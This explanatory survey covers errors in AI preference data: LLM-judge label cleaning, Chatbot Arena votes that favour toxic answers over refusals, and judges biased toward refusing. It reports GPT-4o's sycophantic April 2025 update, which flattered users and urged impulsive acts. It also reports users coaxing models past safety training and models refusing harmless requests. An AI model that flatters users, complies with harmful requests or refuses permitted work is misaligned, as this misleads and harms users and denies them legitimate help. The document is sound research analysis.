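*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) combines the neighbour comparison from the previous section with an LLM judge. A language model selects a small set of suspect labels, so the more expensive judge evaluates only about 5% of the pairs.

The method starts by finding the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then sees the conversation and both answers in random order, and the team records the probability it gives to the answer that the human chose. Next, the model sees one neighbour with its label as a worked example before answering the same question again. The change in log-probability measures how far that example supports the label:

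$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(\ell_i \mid \text{pair } i,\ \text{example } j) - \log P(\ell_i \mid \text{pair } i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the recorded choice for pair $i$. If its probability falls from 50% to 20% after the example, $\Delta_{ij}$ is $\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or −0.92. The team repeats this for each neighbour and averages the 15 changes to get $e_i$. Some subjects produce larger changes than others, so the final score compares $e_i$ with the averages for nearby pairs:

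$$A_i = \frac{e_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $e$ across the pair and its neighbours.

The title refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit within a group by averaging how much each member adds to every possible subset of the others. Testing all subsets of 15 neighbours would take 32,768 calculations per pair. The first-order version tests each neighbour alone, which takes 16 calculations, including one without an example. On 200 HelpSteer2 records, its ranking of neighbours had an average correlation of 0.66 with a fuller estimate of the Shapley value. Two halves of that estimate had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so the first-order version loses fairly little.

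Song and colleagues flag scores far from the median in either direction. Very low scores belong to labels that look ordinary until the model is given examples of how people labelled similar pairs. Very high scores belong to labels to which the model gives a low probability from the start, typically about 2.5%, so almost any example raises it. Flagging these high scores is therefore much like asking a model for a second opinion on the labels.

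For each flagged pair, the team picks the neighbour whose example lowered the label's probability most. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then reads the flagged pair and this neighbour together and decides whether either label is clearly wrong.

In one flagged test pair, a user who has had a few drinks thinks he is fine to drive. The chosen answer suggests he try driving to find out, while the rejected answer advises him not to drive and offers to call a car. In the neighbouring pair, a user asks for help cheating on a drink-driving charge, and the label correctly favours a refusal. Gemini judged the first pair's label wrong, and it is hard to imagine a labelling policy that would support that label.

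### What the flags found

| | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 160,800 | 8,552 |
| Flagged | 8,500 | 450 |
| Flagged labels judged wrong | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Random labels judged wrong | 14.9% | 18.4% |

Flagged labels were about twice as likely to be wrong as random ones in the training data, and 1.7 times as likely in the test data. The flags are therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but most errors were not flagged. If 18.4% of all test labels are wrong by Gemini's standard, that is about 1,570 errors, of which roughly 140, or 9%, were flagged. The same calculation for the training data gives 11%.

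A simpler alternative is to train with DPO for 600 steps and flag the pairs with the highest loss. Given one wrong and one correct label, this ranks the wrong one as more suspect 71% of the time, compared with 66% for Song and colleagues' score, and uses a similar amount of compute. But the developer has to train on the uncleaned data first.

The errors included unsafe labels, such as choices that favoured a harmful instruction over a refusal, but also choices that favoured an *unnecessary* refusal over a helpful answer, invented facts, and answers cut off in mid-sentence. Song and colleagues don't count the errors of each type. Correcting the unsafe labels makes a model refuse more, while correcting the choices that favoured unnecessary refusals makes it refuse less, so the total of 3,873 flawed training records doesn't show whether the cleaning increased or reduced refusals overall.

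### Three judges, one verdict in 48% of cases

To check whether the test errors depended on Gemini, Song and colleagues also gave the flagged test pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs.

This is not much better than chance. If the judges had given their verdicts independently at those rates, all three would have agreed in

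$$0.384 \times 0.350 \times 0.252 + 0.616 \times 0.650 \times 0.748 = 0.33$$

or 33% of cases.

Differences in how readily the judges call a label wrong can't explain most of their disagreement, though Song and colleagues consider them the main cause. If the judges ranked the cases identically and differed only in where they drew the line, Llama and Gemini would find an error in every case where Claude did. All three would find an error in 25.2% of cases and no error in 61.6%, so they would agree in 87%. They actually agreed in 48%, which means that they largely disagreed about *which* labels were wrong. Random variation explains only some of this, since Gemini repeated its verdict in 91% of the training cases that the team tested twice.

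The flagged pairs are probably harder than average, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher. Still, repairing labels with different judges produces different datasets. Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong among the flagged test pairs and their neighbours. At least two judges agreed on 118, and all three on only 38.

Song and colleagues also checked the verdicts against three language models outside the judging panel. These models disagreed with about 37% of all test labels, but with 73–83% of those that Gemini had judged wrong and 87–95% of the 38 unanimous cases. They also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, so part of the effect comes from selecting labels that language models tend to disagree with, which weakens the support for the verdicts. Song and colleagues concede that the models and judges may share the same leanings, and they collected no new human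 labels to test this.

### Training on the repaired labels

After 1,200 steps of DPO on the uncleaned data, Qwen3.5-9B's rankings matched the labels on 71% of pairs in a clean sample, but on only 41% of pairs whose labels Gemini judged wrong. For most of the latter, it had learned the opposite preference, because sound labels on similar pairs outweighed the wrong ones. An error that most annotators share wouldn't stand out in this way.

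Song and colleagues then trained a new model on each of four versions of the data. They tested it on the original test labels and on 142 wrong test labels that they had flipped:

| Training data | Original test labels | 142 flipped test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors removed | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| All flagged pairs removed | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Errors mostly flipped | 68.96% | 70.42% |

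Cleaning helped only slightly. The largest gain was about 44 pairs out of 8,535 on the original test labels, and five pairs out of 142 on the flipped labels. A second run on the mostly flipped data scored 68.55% on the original labels and 72.54% on the flipped ones, so one run per version isn't enough to tell whether removing or flipping is better. In a further test with five runs each, flipping consistently beat no cleaning on the 142 flipped labels, by 3.6 points.

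Removing every flagged pair requires no judge, but it discards 4,969 pairs that Gemini had judged consistent. To limit this loss, the team kept every pair that appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other pair. A label on a rare subject may look odd only because it has no close neighbours, and the pair may be the only example of how to handle a particular risk.

All these figures measure how well a model ranks existing answers. Song and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained models wrote safer answers, and they don't say how many of their 2,890 flips favoured a refusal.

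### How a judge's refusal habits bias the labels

A judge that likes refusals too much makes errors in one direction. Let $m$ be the margin for refusing over complying that the labelling policy supports, and let $b$ be the judge's extra liking for refusals. The chance that the judge picks the refusal is then

$$P(\text{judge picks the refusal}) = \sigma(m+b)$$

Suppose a user asks how to kill a stuck computer process, and the policy clearly favours helping, with $m=-2$. An unbiased judge picks the refusal 12% of the time, but a judge with a bias of $b=3$ towards refusal picks it 73% of the time. Flipping labels to match the biased judge would reverse many correct votes against unnecessary refusals, and a model trained on those labels would become more cautious.

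A judge that favours detailed answers has a negative $b$. On a request that should be refused under the policy, with $m=2$, an unbiased judge picks the refusal 88% of the time, while a judge with $b=-3$ picks it only 27% of the time. Cleaning with the biased judge would introduce new directional error, because it would create unsafe labels that all fall on correct refusals.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. For reward models trained on overlapping data, like those that Yeh and colleagues used, the error rate of a vote is probably somewhere between these extremes.

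An auditor can measure the judge's bias before cleaning the data. She needs two sets of pairs, one where the policy calls for a refusal and one where a refusal would be unnecessary, both labelled by people who know the policy. Comparing the judge's error rates on the two sets shows whether it favours refusing or complying. After cleaning, she should count the labels flipped towards refusing separately from those flipped towards complying.

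Language-model judges also sometimes fail to return a verdict. Song and colleagues got none for 15 of their 8,500 flagged training pairs because the judge's safety filter blocked the request. Though few, the blocked pairs probably contained some of the most harmful text in the dataset. Without a verdict, the team had no basis for correcting those labels.

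## Chatbot Arena: how often voters choose the unsafe answer

Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, choose their own tasks, whereas Anthropic gave a task to the workers who labelled HH-RLHF. Visitors type any prompt they like and see answers from two unnamed language models. They then vote for one answer or declare a tie, with no safety policy to follow.

Arena uses the votes to rank models and has released samples of them. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a winner, so researchers have used the records as preference pairs to train reward models. A vote against a correct refusal becomes an unsafe label in the training data.

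### A topic where weak models outranked GPT-4

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, built a tool that finds the subjects on which a model does badly. It sorts prompts into a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the ability each prompt tests, leaving out the prompt's specific content.
2. The tool computes an embedding of each description, so that it can group similar abilities.
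3. A clustering algorithm splits the prompts into groups and keeps splitting each group until every branch ends in a single prompt. At each split it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the prompts most clearly.
4. A language model names the groups from the bottom up, by summarising the descriptions of the smaller groups inside each one.

The team built such a tree for Arena and ranked 64 models separately at each node (a group of prompts). It then looked for nodes where a strong model ranked unexpectedly low. At one node, the small open models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

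The node contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied with them. Its name, "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", sounds harmless, probably because the first step describes the skill of handling a request and leaves out the request itself.

To measure this, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags text containing violence, hate, sexual material and similar content. It flagged 4.72% of all instructions on Arena and 19.50% of those at the node. The team then took the pairs in which the tool flagged exactly one answer. The other was often a refusal.

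| Result of the vote | All such pairs | Pairs at the node |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answer won | 50.89% | 86.84% |
| Tie | 21.09% | 10.53% |
| Non-toxic answer won | 28.02% | 2.63% |
| Toxic answer's share of decided votes | 64% | 97% |

Zeng and colleagues report the first row, and also that the non-toxic answer failed to win in 71.98% of all such pairs and in 97.37% of those at the node. The other figures follow from those. The 71.98% includes ties, which favour neither answer. If a developer drops the ties, about 64% of the remaining labels favour the toxic answer. By the earlier formula for a single group of pairs, a reward model would then learn a margin of $\ln(50.89/28.02)$, or 0.60, in that answer's favour.

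The node's results are more extreme but less reliable. Zeng and colleagues don't say how many pairs they cover, and the percentages could come from as few as 38 pairs, with 33 wins for the toxic answer, four ties and one loss. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the toxic answer's win rate would run from about 73% to 94%. The team also picked this node because its ranking looked strange, and choosing nodes that way tends to select extreme results.

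The flagged prompts probably don't explain the whole ranking. Suppose GPT-4 normally beats a weak model in 76% of decided votes, but wins only 3% when it refuses a toxic request and the weak model complies. If that happened on 19.5% of the node's prompts, GPT-4 would still win 62% overall. For GPT-4 to fall behind, it would have to happen on about 36% of the prompts. The tool may have missed many toxic requests, as Zeng and colleagues suspect. Ji and colleagues had earlier found that OpenAI's tool caught only 5% of unsafe answers in their data. But GPT-4 may also have refused harmless requests at this node, or the ranking may rest on too few votes.

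*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by fitting an economic model of users' choices to Arena's votes. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts.

### How voters and AI judges rate refusals

Refusals, like toxic answers, can be used to look for unsafe labels. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 Arena pairs, each with a single prompt and two answers. He separated ethical refusals, where the model declines because a request is illegal, harmful or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it declines because it lacks information or an ability, such as access to current gold prices. He counted answers that gave both reasons as ethical refusals. He put disclaimers, where the model voices a concern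 but still attempts the task, in separate categories.

Pasch used RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify nearly 100,000 answers. To train and test it, he searched for pairs with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and labelled 3,500 answers from them by hand. The model matched 88% of the labels he had held back for testing.

That test was easier than the real task in one respect. Refusals and disclaimers made up 59% of the hand-labelled answers but only 13% of the full dataset, so the classifier has many more chances there to mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal or disclaimer. Such mistakes would mostly make voters' dislike of refusals look weaker than it is, because ordinary answers win more often and would raise the refusals' apparent win rate.

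Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ordinary answers 36%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. They did better when they were longer or their wording was closer to the prompt, so voters weren't reacting only to the refusal itself.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same answers. GPT-4o gave ethical refusals a win rate of 31%, almost four times the voters' figure. Part of that difference arises because the judges declared fewer ties: GPT-4o called a tie on 9% of comparisons involving an ordinary answer, and voters on 31%. Leaving out ties gives a fairer comparison:

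| Type of answer | Number of answers | Wins with voters | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges rated technical refusals much as voters did, but rated ethical refusals far more favourably. Voters liked ethical refusals least, whereas both judges preferred them to technical refusals. The formula for a judge's bias towards refusing gives a $b$ of about 1.35 for GPT-4o and 1.06 for Llama 3 when voters, rather than a policy, are the standard.

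Pasch calls this gap a moderation bias. He suspects that safety training has led the judges to favour refusals, although his experiment doesn't test this. He also takes no position on whether the voters or the judges are right. Replacing Arena's voters with GPT-4o would produce more labels that favour refusal, but we can't tell from these figures how many of those labels a safety policy would support.

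### Refusals are rare in everyday feedback

Users also judge answers while they chat, by thanking the model, complaining or rephrasing a request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M from Arena's website and WildChat from a free chatbot service. From each, they sampled 1,000 turns with positive feedback, 1,000 with negative feedback and 1,000 at random.

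Refusals made up around 2.5% of the model's answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. They were about as common before complaints as before praise. The team concluded that users mostly complain about poor answers, not refusals.

This is compatible with Pasch's findings because the two studies measure different things. Ethical refusals were also rare on Arena, at 2.7% of answers. They lost heavily, but by Pasch's figures they account for only about 4% of all losing answers. A small share of the complaints can still reflect a strong and consistent preference against refusing, and such a preference produces directional error.

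A penalty of this size would also be hard to detect in the dialogue study. If the penalty were the same as on Arena, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 27 ethical refusals, and 1,000 disliked answers would contain about 40. But Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and in their test on fully annotated conversations, only 61% of the turns it identified as feedback were feedback. Errors at that rate would reduce the 40 to about 35, and the difference between 27 and 35 could easily be due to chance.

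Some dissatisfied users leave without complaining, so their dissatisfaction doesn't appear as negative feedback in the dialogue. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the same two sources of conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

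Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. When Liu, Zhang and Choi read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get round the model's safety training and praised it to encourage it to continue. A developer who trains on positive feedback would reward those answers.

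### When a vote against a refusal is correct

The main objection to using refusal win rates to measure unsafe labels is that votes against unnecessary refusals are sound labels, and Pasch's own data give this objection a good deal of support.

He ran the Moderation API on every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

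| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

These shares imply about 340 votes against refusals of flagged prompts and about 1,020 against refusals of the others. So about three quarters of the votes against ethical refusals were on prompts that the tool did not flag. If the tool were always right, those votes would be sound labels.

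It isn't always right, of course. The tool misses harmful requests, and it also flags some that many policies allow, such as a violent scene for a novel. Still, refusals of flagged prompts lost about four times as often as they won, so voters' dislike of refusing isn't confined to harmless requests. They were more tolerant when the tool flagged a request as illicit: there, refusals won 15% and lost 34%. On prompts flagged as sexual they won 5% and lost 57%, but only 42 refusals fall in that group. (Pasch prints exactly the same percentages for violent prompts, which may be a copying error.)

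Even when a request does call for a refusal, someone who votes against one may be choosing another safe answer, such as a refusal that explains itself or an answer that helps only with the harmless part of the request. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Pasch doesn't say what kind of answer beat the refusals of flagged prompts, so we can't use his figures to separate votes for safe answers from votes for dangerous instructions.

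Zeng and colleagues examined the answers instead of the prompts. When a toxic answer beats a non-toxic one, the voter has chosen flagged text, so the winner can't be a better-worded refusal. Their 64% is therefore the best available estimate of how often Arena's voters choose the unsafe answer when only one of the two is unsafe. But it depends on the same tool, so some winning answers may be violent fiction that a policy permits, and some losing ones may have been useless for other reasons.

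The other studies can't distinguish unsafe labels from sound ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi counted refusals without checking whether the requests warranted them. Kireyev compared the same kind of prompt with and without a refusal, which isolates the effect of refusing better than Pasch's averages do. But users may leave after a justified refusal as readily as after an unnecessary one. The AI judges' verdicts don't show which labels are unsafe either, because the judges may rate refusals too highly.

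A direct test would be to draw a random sample of the roughly 1,360 ethical refusals that lost and have people who know the labelling policy review it. They would judge whether each request called for a refusal and whether the winning answer broke the policy. Only votes that meet both conditions are clearly unsafe labels.

### User votes in GPT-4o's reward

User votes have also shaped a widely used product. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

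OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

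An invented example shows how a mixture of rewards can tip. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the user reward has weight $w$ and the main reward $1-w$, the honest answer's total advantage is

$$(1-w)\cdot 1 - w\cdot 2 = 1 - 3w$$

The honest answer scores higher overall while $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward still scores the honest one higher by the same margin. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

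The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and measured their reactions, partly with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and so no figures to support their impression. It released the update based on the users' response.

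OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a thumbs-up for flattery was wrong by the company's written standard, even if the user meant it sincerely. It is uncertain how much these votes contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is only that each change may have played a part, and the company doesn't report a version trained without the user reward.

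OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. After the fuller review, it also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when trial users like the model.

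## Finding and reversing Arena's votes against refusals

Pasch set out to measure how Arena's voters treat refusals, but a developer with a new set of votes may not know which behaviours to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing them beforehand. It first uses a sparse autoencoder to list the ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ, then uses the votes to estimate which of those differences are associated with winning.

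Arena voters penalised refusals more than any other feature of an answer. The team flipped up to 1,000 of the votes against refusals, and a reward model trained on the changed data did much better on a safety test. The test doesn't measure whether the model also learned to favour unnecessary refusals.

Movva and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025. The 2026 conference version gives the same Arena results and adds tests of the method's stability and a discussion of its limits.

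### From votes to patterns in four steps

The team combined Arena's two largest releases of votes, about 240,000 comparisons in total. They removed conversations that weren't in English, very long ones, and questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems, because embeddings capture little about whether an answer is correct. They also shuffled which answer counted as A and which as B.

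**Subtracting the embeddings.** An OpenAI embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. The team subtracts one list from the other:

$$\mathbf e_\Delta = \mathbf e_A - \mathbf e_B$$

Anything the answers share, such as their subject, largely cancels out. The remaining list of numbers describes how they differ, but a person cannot interpret any single number in it.

**Training the sparse autoencoder.** The autoencoder converts each list of differences into 32 features, about four of which are active (nonzero), and is trained to reconstruct the original list from those four. It can do this well across the whole dataset only if each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs. The limit of four is an average. In a batch of 100 pairs, the autoencoder keeps the 400 strongest of 3,200 feature values, so one pair may have seven active features and another only two.

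A feature's value can be positive or negative. If the feature represents refusal, a positive value means that A refuses more than B, and a negative value means that B refuses more. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, and the team found that such autoencoders wasted features by learning "A refuses" and "B refuses" separately.

These two steps don't use the votes at all, so a developer can run them before paying for any labels. If both answers comply in every pair, no vote can express a preference about refusing, and no feature for refusing will appear. (*SAFER (2025)* applies a sparse autoencoder to the internal activations of a reward model instead, which requires training the reward model first.)

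To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with very high values of that feature and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different pairs. For each description, GPT-5 mini judges which answer fits the description better in 300 held-out pairs where the feature is active, recording +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The team keeps the description whose scores correlate best with the feature's values. It drops the feature if that correlation could plausibly be due to chance, after allowing for the number of features tested. On Arena, 22 of the 32 features remained.

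This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average over all features in the team's seven datasets was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read pairs with a range of values.

**Relating the features to the votes.** For each feature $j$, the team fits a logistic regression to the votes, leaving out ties:

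$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell_\Delta$ is the number of words in A minus the number in B, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Raising $z_j$ by one standard deviation multiplies A's odds of winning by $e^{\beta_j}$. The regression includes length because voters often favour longer answers and refusals tend to be short. Without the length term, it would attribute some of the losses caused by brevity to refusing.

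To get a figure that is easier to read, the team replaces $z_j$ with 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, and ignores pairs where the feature is inactive. The change in win rate is the average, over those pairs, of

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

A change of −31 points means that the answer with the feature wins 34.5% of votes against an equally long answer, which wins the other 65.5%. It doesn't mean a fall from 50% to 19%. If answers with the feature win a share $w$ of these votes, A wins $w$ of the time when it has the feature and $1-w$ of the time when B has it, so the change is $2w-1$.

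### What wins and loses votes on Arena

The third column below converts each published change into a share of votes in this way:

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Votes won at equal length | Pairs in which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | −31 points | 34.5% | 16% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 39.5% | 22% |
| Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 59.5% | 45% |
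| No sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points | 43% | 9% |
| Generic one-sentence refusal | −8 points | 46% | 4% |
| Explicit content instead of a refusal | +1 point | 50.5% | 8% |

Pasch found that refusals did worse, with ethical refusals winning 14% of decided votes and technical refusals 26%. The two results are compatible because the regression does not count the votes that refusals lose for being short. The refusal feature is also active in 16% of pairs, whereas an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature must also pick up milder differences, such as one answer being more reluctant than the other.

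The preference for sexual content is distinct from the dislike of refusals. The 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content didn't change when the team removed every pair with an explicit refusal, and it persisted when the regression controlled for the refusal feature. Some voters evidently choose the more sexual of two answers that both attempt the task. Whether these votes count as unsafe labels depends on the labelling policy. Under a policy that permits adult fiction, many of them would be a matter of taste.

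The last row of the table doesn't fit this account well. If voters dislike refusals and like sexual content, an explicit answer should easily beat a refusal, but the feature with that description makes almost no difference to which answer wins. Movva and colleagues don't discuss this. The most likely reason is that the description is imprecise and the feature also responds to other kinds of pair. An auditor who read only that row would have concluded that voters had no preference between explicit answers and refusals.

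The effect is reversed in HH-RLHF, where an answer loses 14 points for engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. In PKU-SafeRLHF, an answer loses between 21 and 34 points for each of three features that describe helping with harmful requests or wrongdoing. A developer who mixes Arena's votes with either dataset is therefore training one model on conflicting labels.

The HH-RLHF figure needs more caution than the Arena one. It averages over the helpfulness and red-teaming tasks, which may themselves disagree about refusals. The features also explain that dataset poorly. The team measured this with AUC, the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5:

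| Model used to predict the labels | Arena | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The sparse autoencoder's features | 0.700 | 0.587 |
| Full embeddings of the answers | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| Reward model trained on the dataset | 0.716 | 0.789 |

A few readable features predict votes on Arena almost as well as a reward model does. On HH-RLHF, such features capture less than a third of what the reward model learned, so they may miss other important patterns.

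The checks added for the conference support the choice of a sparse autoencoder. When the team replaced it with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, an average of 4.9 out of 32 features had a description that passed the test, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder. Retraining the autoencoder on HH-RLHF from a different random start, or with a different embedding model, produced features with similar descriptions. The team didn't report these stability checks for Arena.

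### How a search for principles missed the pattern

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and recover a list that would reproduce them:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

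Here $c$ is a list of at most $n$ principles, $p_o$ are the original human choices, and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain the choices.
2. An embedding model groups similar principles.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group.
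4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, to test how well it predicts the human choices.
5. The principles that do best in the test form the final list.

Movva and colleagues ran their own method and Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets and took the top ten features from each. On Arena, seven of the features from their method were statistically significant predictors of the vote, compared with four from Inverse Constitutional AI. None of those four captured the preference for unsafe answers.

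The method may have missed the rule against refusing partly because it is designed to find principles that raise overall agreement, and this rule applies to only 16% of Arena's pairs. If the rule predicts 65.5% of those votes correctly and the votes on all other pairs are guessed, total agreement rises from 50% to about 52.5%. But rarity can't be the whole reason, because the method also missed the preference for headings and lists, which applies to 45% of pairs and would raise agreement by over four points.

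The principles it did produce for Arena were broad, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". Any answer that complies with a toxic request addresses it better than a refusal does, so a principle like this can cover votes against refusals without anyone noticing what those votes have in common. The harmless name of EVALTREE's node hid a group of toxic requests in a similar way.

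Inverse Constitutional AI sometimes performed at least as well as the team's method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method produced eight significant features, but when the team put all 20 features into one regression, eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles remained significant and only four of the team's features did. An auditor looking for unsafe labels has good reason to run both methods.

### Flipping up to 1,000 labels

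The refusal feature also gives each pair a value, which can be used to find the labels behind the pattern. Movva and colleagues sorted the pairs by the size of that value. In the top pairs, one model refused and the other often produced unsafe text, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top pairs and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B on the resulting data.

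They tested it on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models. Each of its 450 safety items has a prompt and four answers, one of them correct. The reward model passes an item if it gives the correct answer the highest score, so random guessing would pass about 25% of items.

| Training data | Safety items passed | Approximate number out of 450 |
|---|---|---|
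| Arena's original votes | 8.9% | 40 |
| Arena with 1,000 pairs flipped | 46.2% | 208 |

A reward model that had learned nothing about safety would pass about 112 items. This one passed only 40, or 8.9%, because training on the votes had led it to rank the correct answer low. After the flips, its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

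There were few flips, as expected with directional error. The one thousand pairs are 0.4% of the two Arena releases, and would still be less than 2% if the team's filters had removed three quarters of the data.

But 46.2% is still a poor score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a public reward model of the same size from the same Llama family, passes 93.1% of the safety items in Malik and colleagues' tests. The flips undid much of the damage, but they didn't make Arena's votes a good source of safety training data.

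Because the team changed only the labels, the comparison is good evidence that those labels caused much of the failure. It is weaker evidence about how best to find or repair them. Once a developer knows that refusals are the problem, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" might find many of the same pairs, but the team doesn't report how its method compares with such a search. It also doesn't report the effect of removing the pairs, although removal scored higher than flipping in most of Yeh and Li's experiments.

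It is also unclear what the team did with the few top pairs in which the voter had already chosen the refusal. Swapping those would turn a sound label into an unsafe one. A safer rule is to have someone confirm that the request warranted a refusal, then mark the refusal as chosen whatever the vote was.

### What the flips did to Arena's rankings

Arena also uses its votes to rank models, and reversing the same 1,000 votes changed the ranking considerably. The ranking uses Elo scores, which come from chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of beating it, and one with a 50-point lead wins 57% of the time.

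After the flips, the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Recent models with high original scores tended to lose the most, and Movva and colleagues suggest that these models refuse less often.

Shifts this large from so few votes are surprising. For an average model to gain 50 points, about seven in every 100 of its results must change from a loss to a win. Each of the 1,000 flips changes one result for each of two models, so 2,000 results change in all. Even if all of these belonged to the 16 models that moved most, those models would have had at most about 1,800 votes each on average. The team doesn't report the number of votes per model. In a ranking based on many more votes, 1,000 flips would cause smaller shifts.

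Movva and colleagues argue that a developer who wouldn't train on these votes shouldn't use them to evaluate models either. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the model that best combines quality and safety. But the adjusted ranking no longer measures what the site's visitors prefer, and it gives a model credit for every refusal among the flipped pairs, including any that were unnecessary.

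### Whether the flipped votes were unsafe

The regression shows that refusals lose votes but not why. In most cases, it controls only for length. Refusals rarely contain headings and lists, which voters like, so some of the 31 points may be a penalty for plain formatting. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not cause the votes, but add that a model can learn from a correlation either way. This is why the repair worked on the reward model regardless of the voters' reasons.

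Another of the team's datasets, Community Alignment, shows that a feature can be a misleading guide to annotators' motives. In this dataset, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the team read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. For example, one user asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand.

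The same could be true of many refusals. In Pasch's data, most of the votes against ethical refusals were on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged, so some of those voters were probably right to object.

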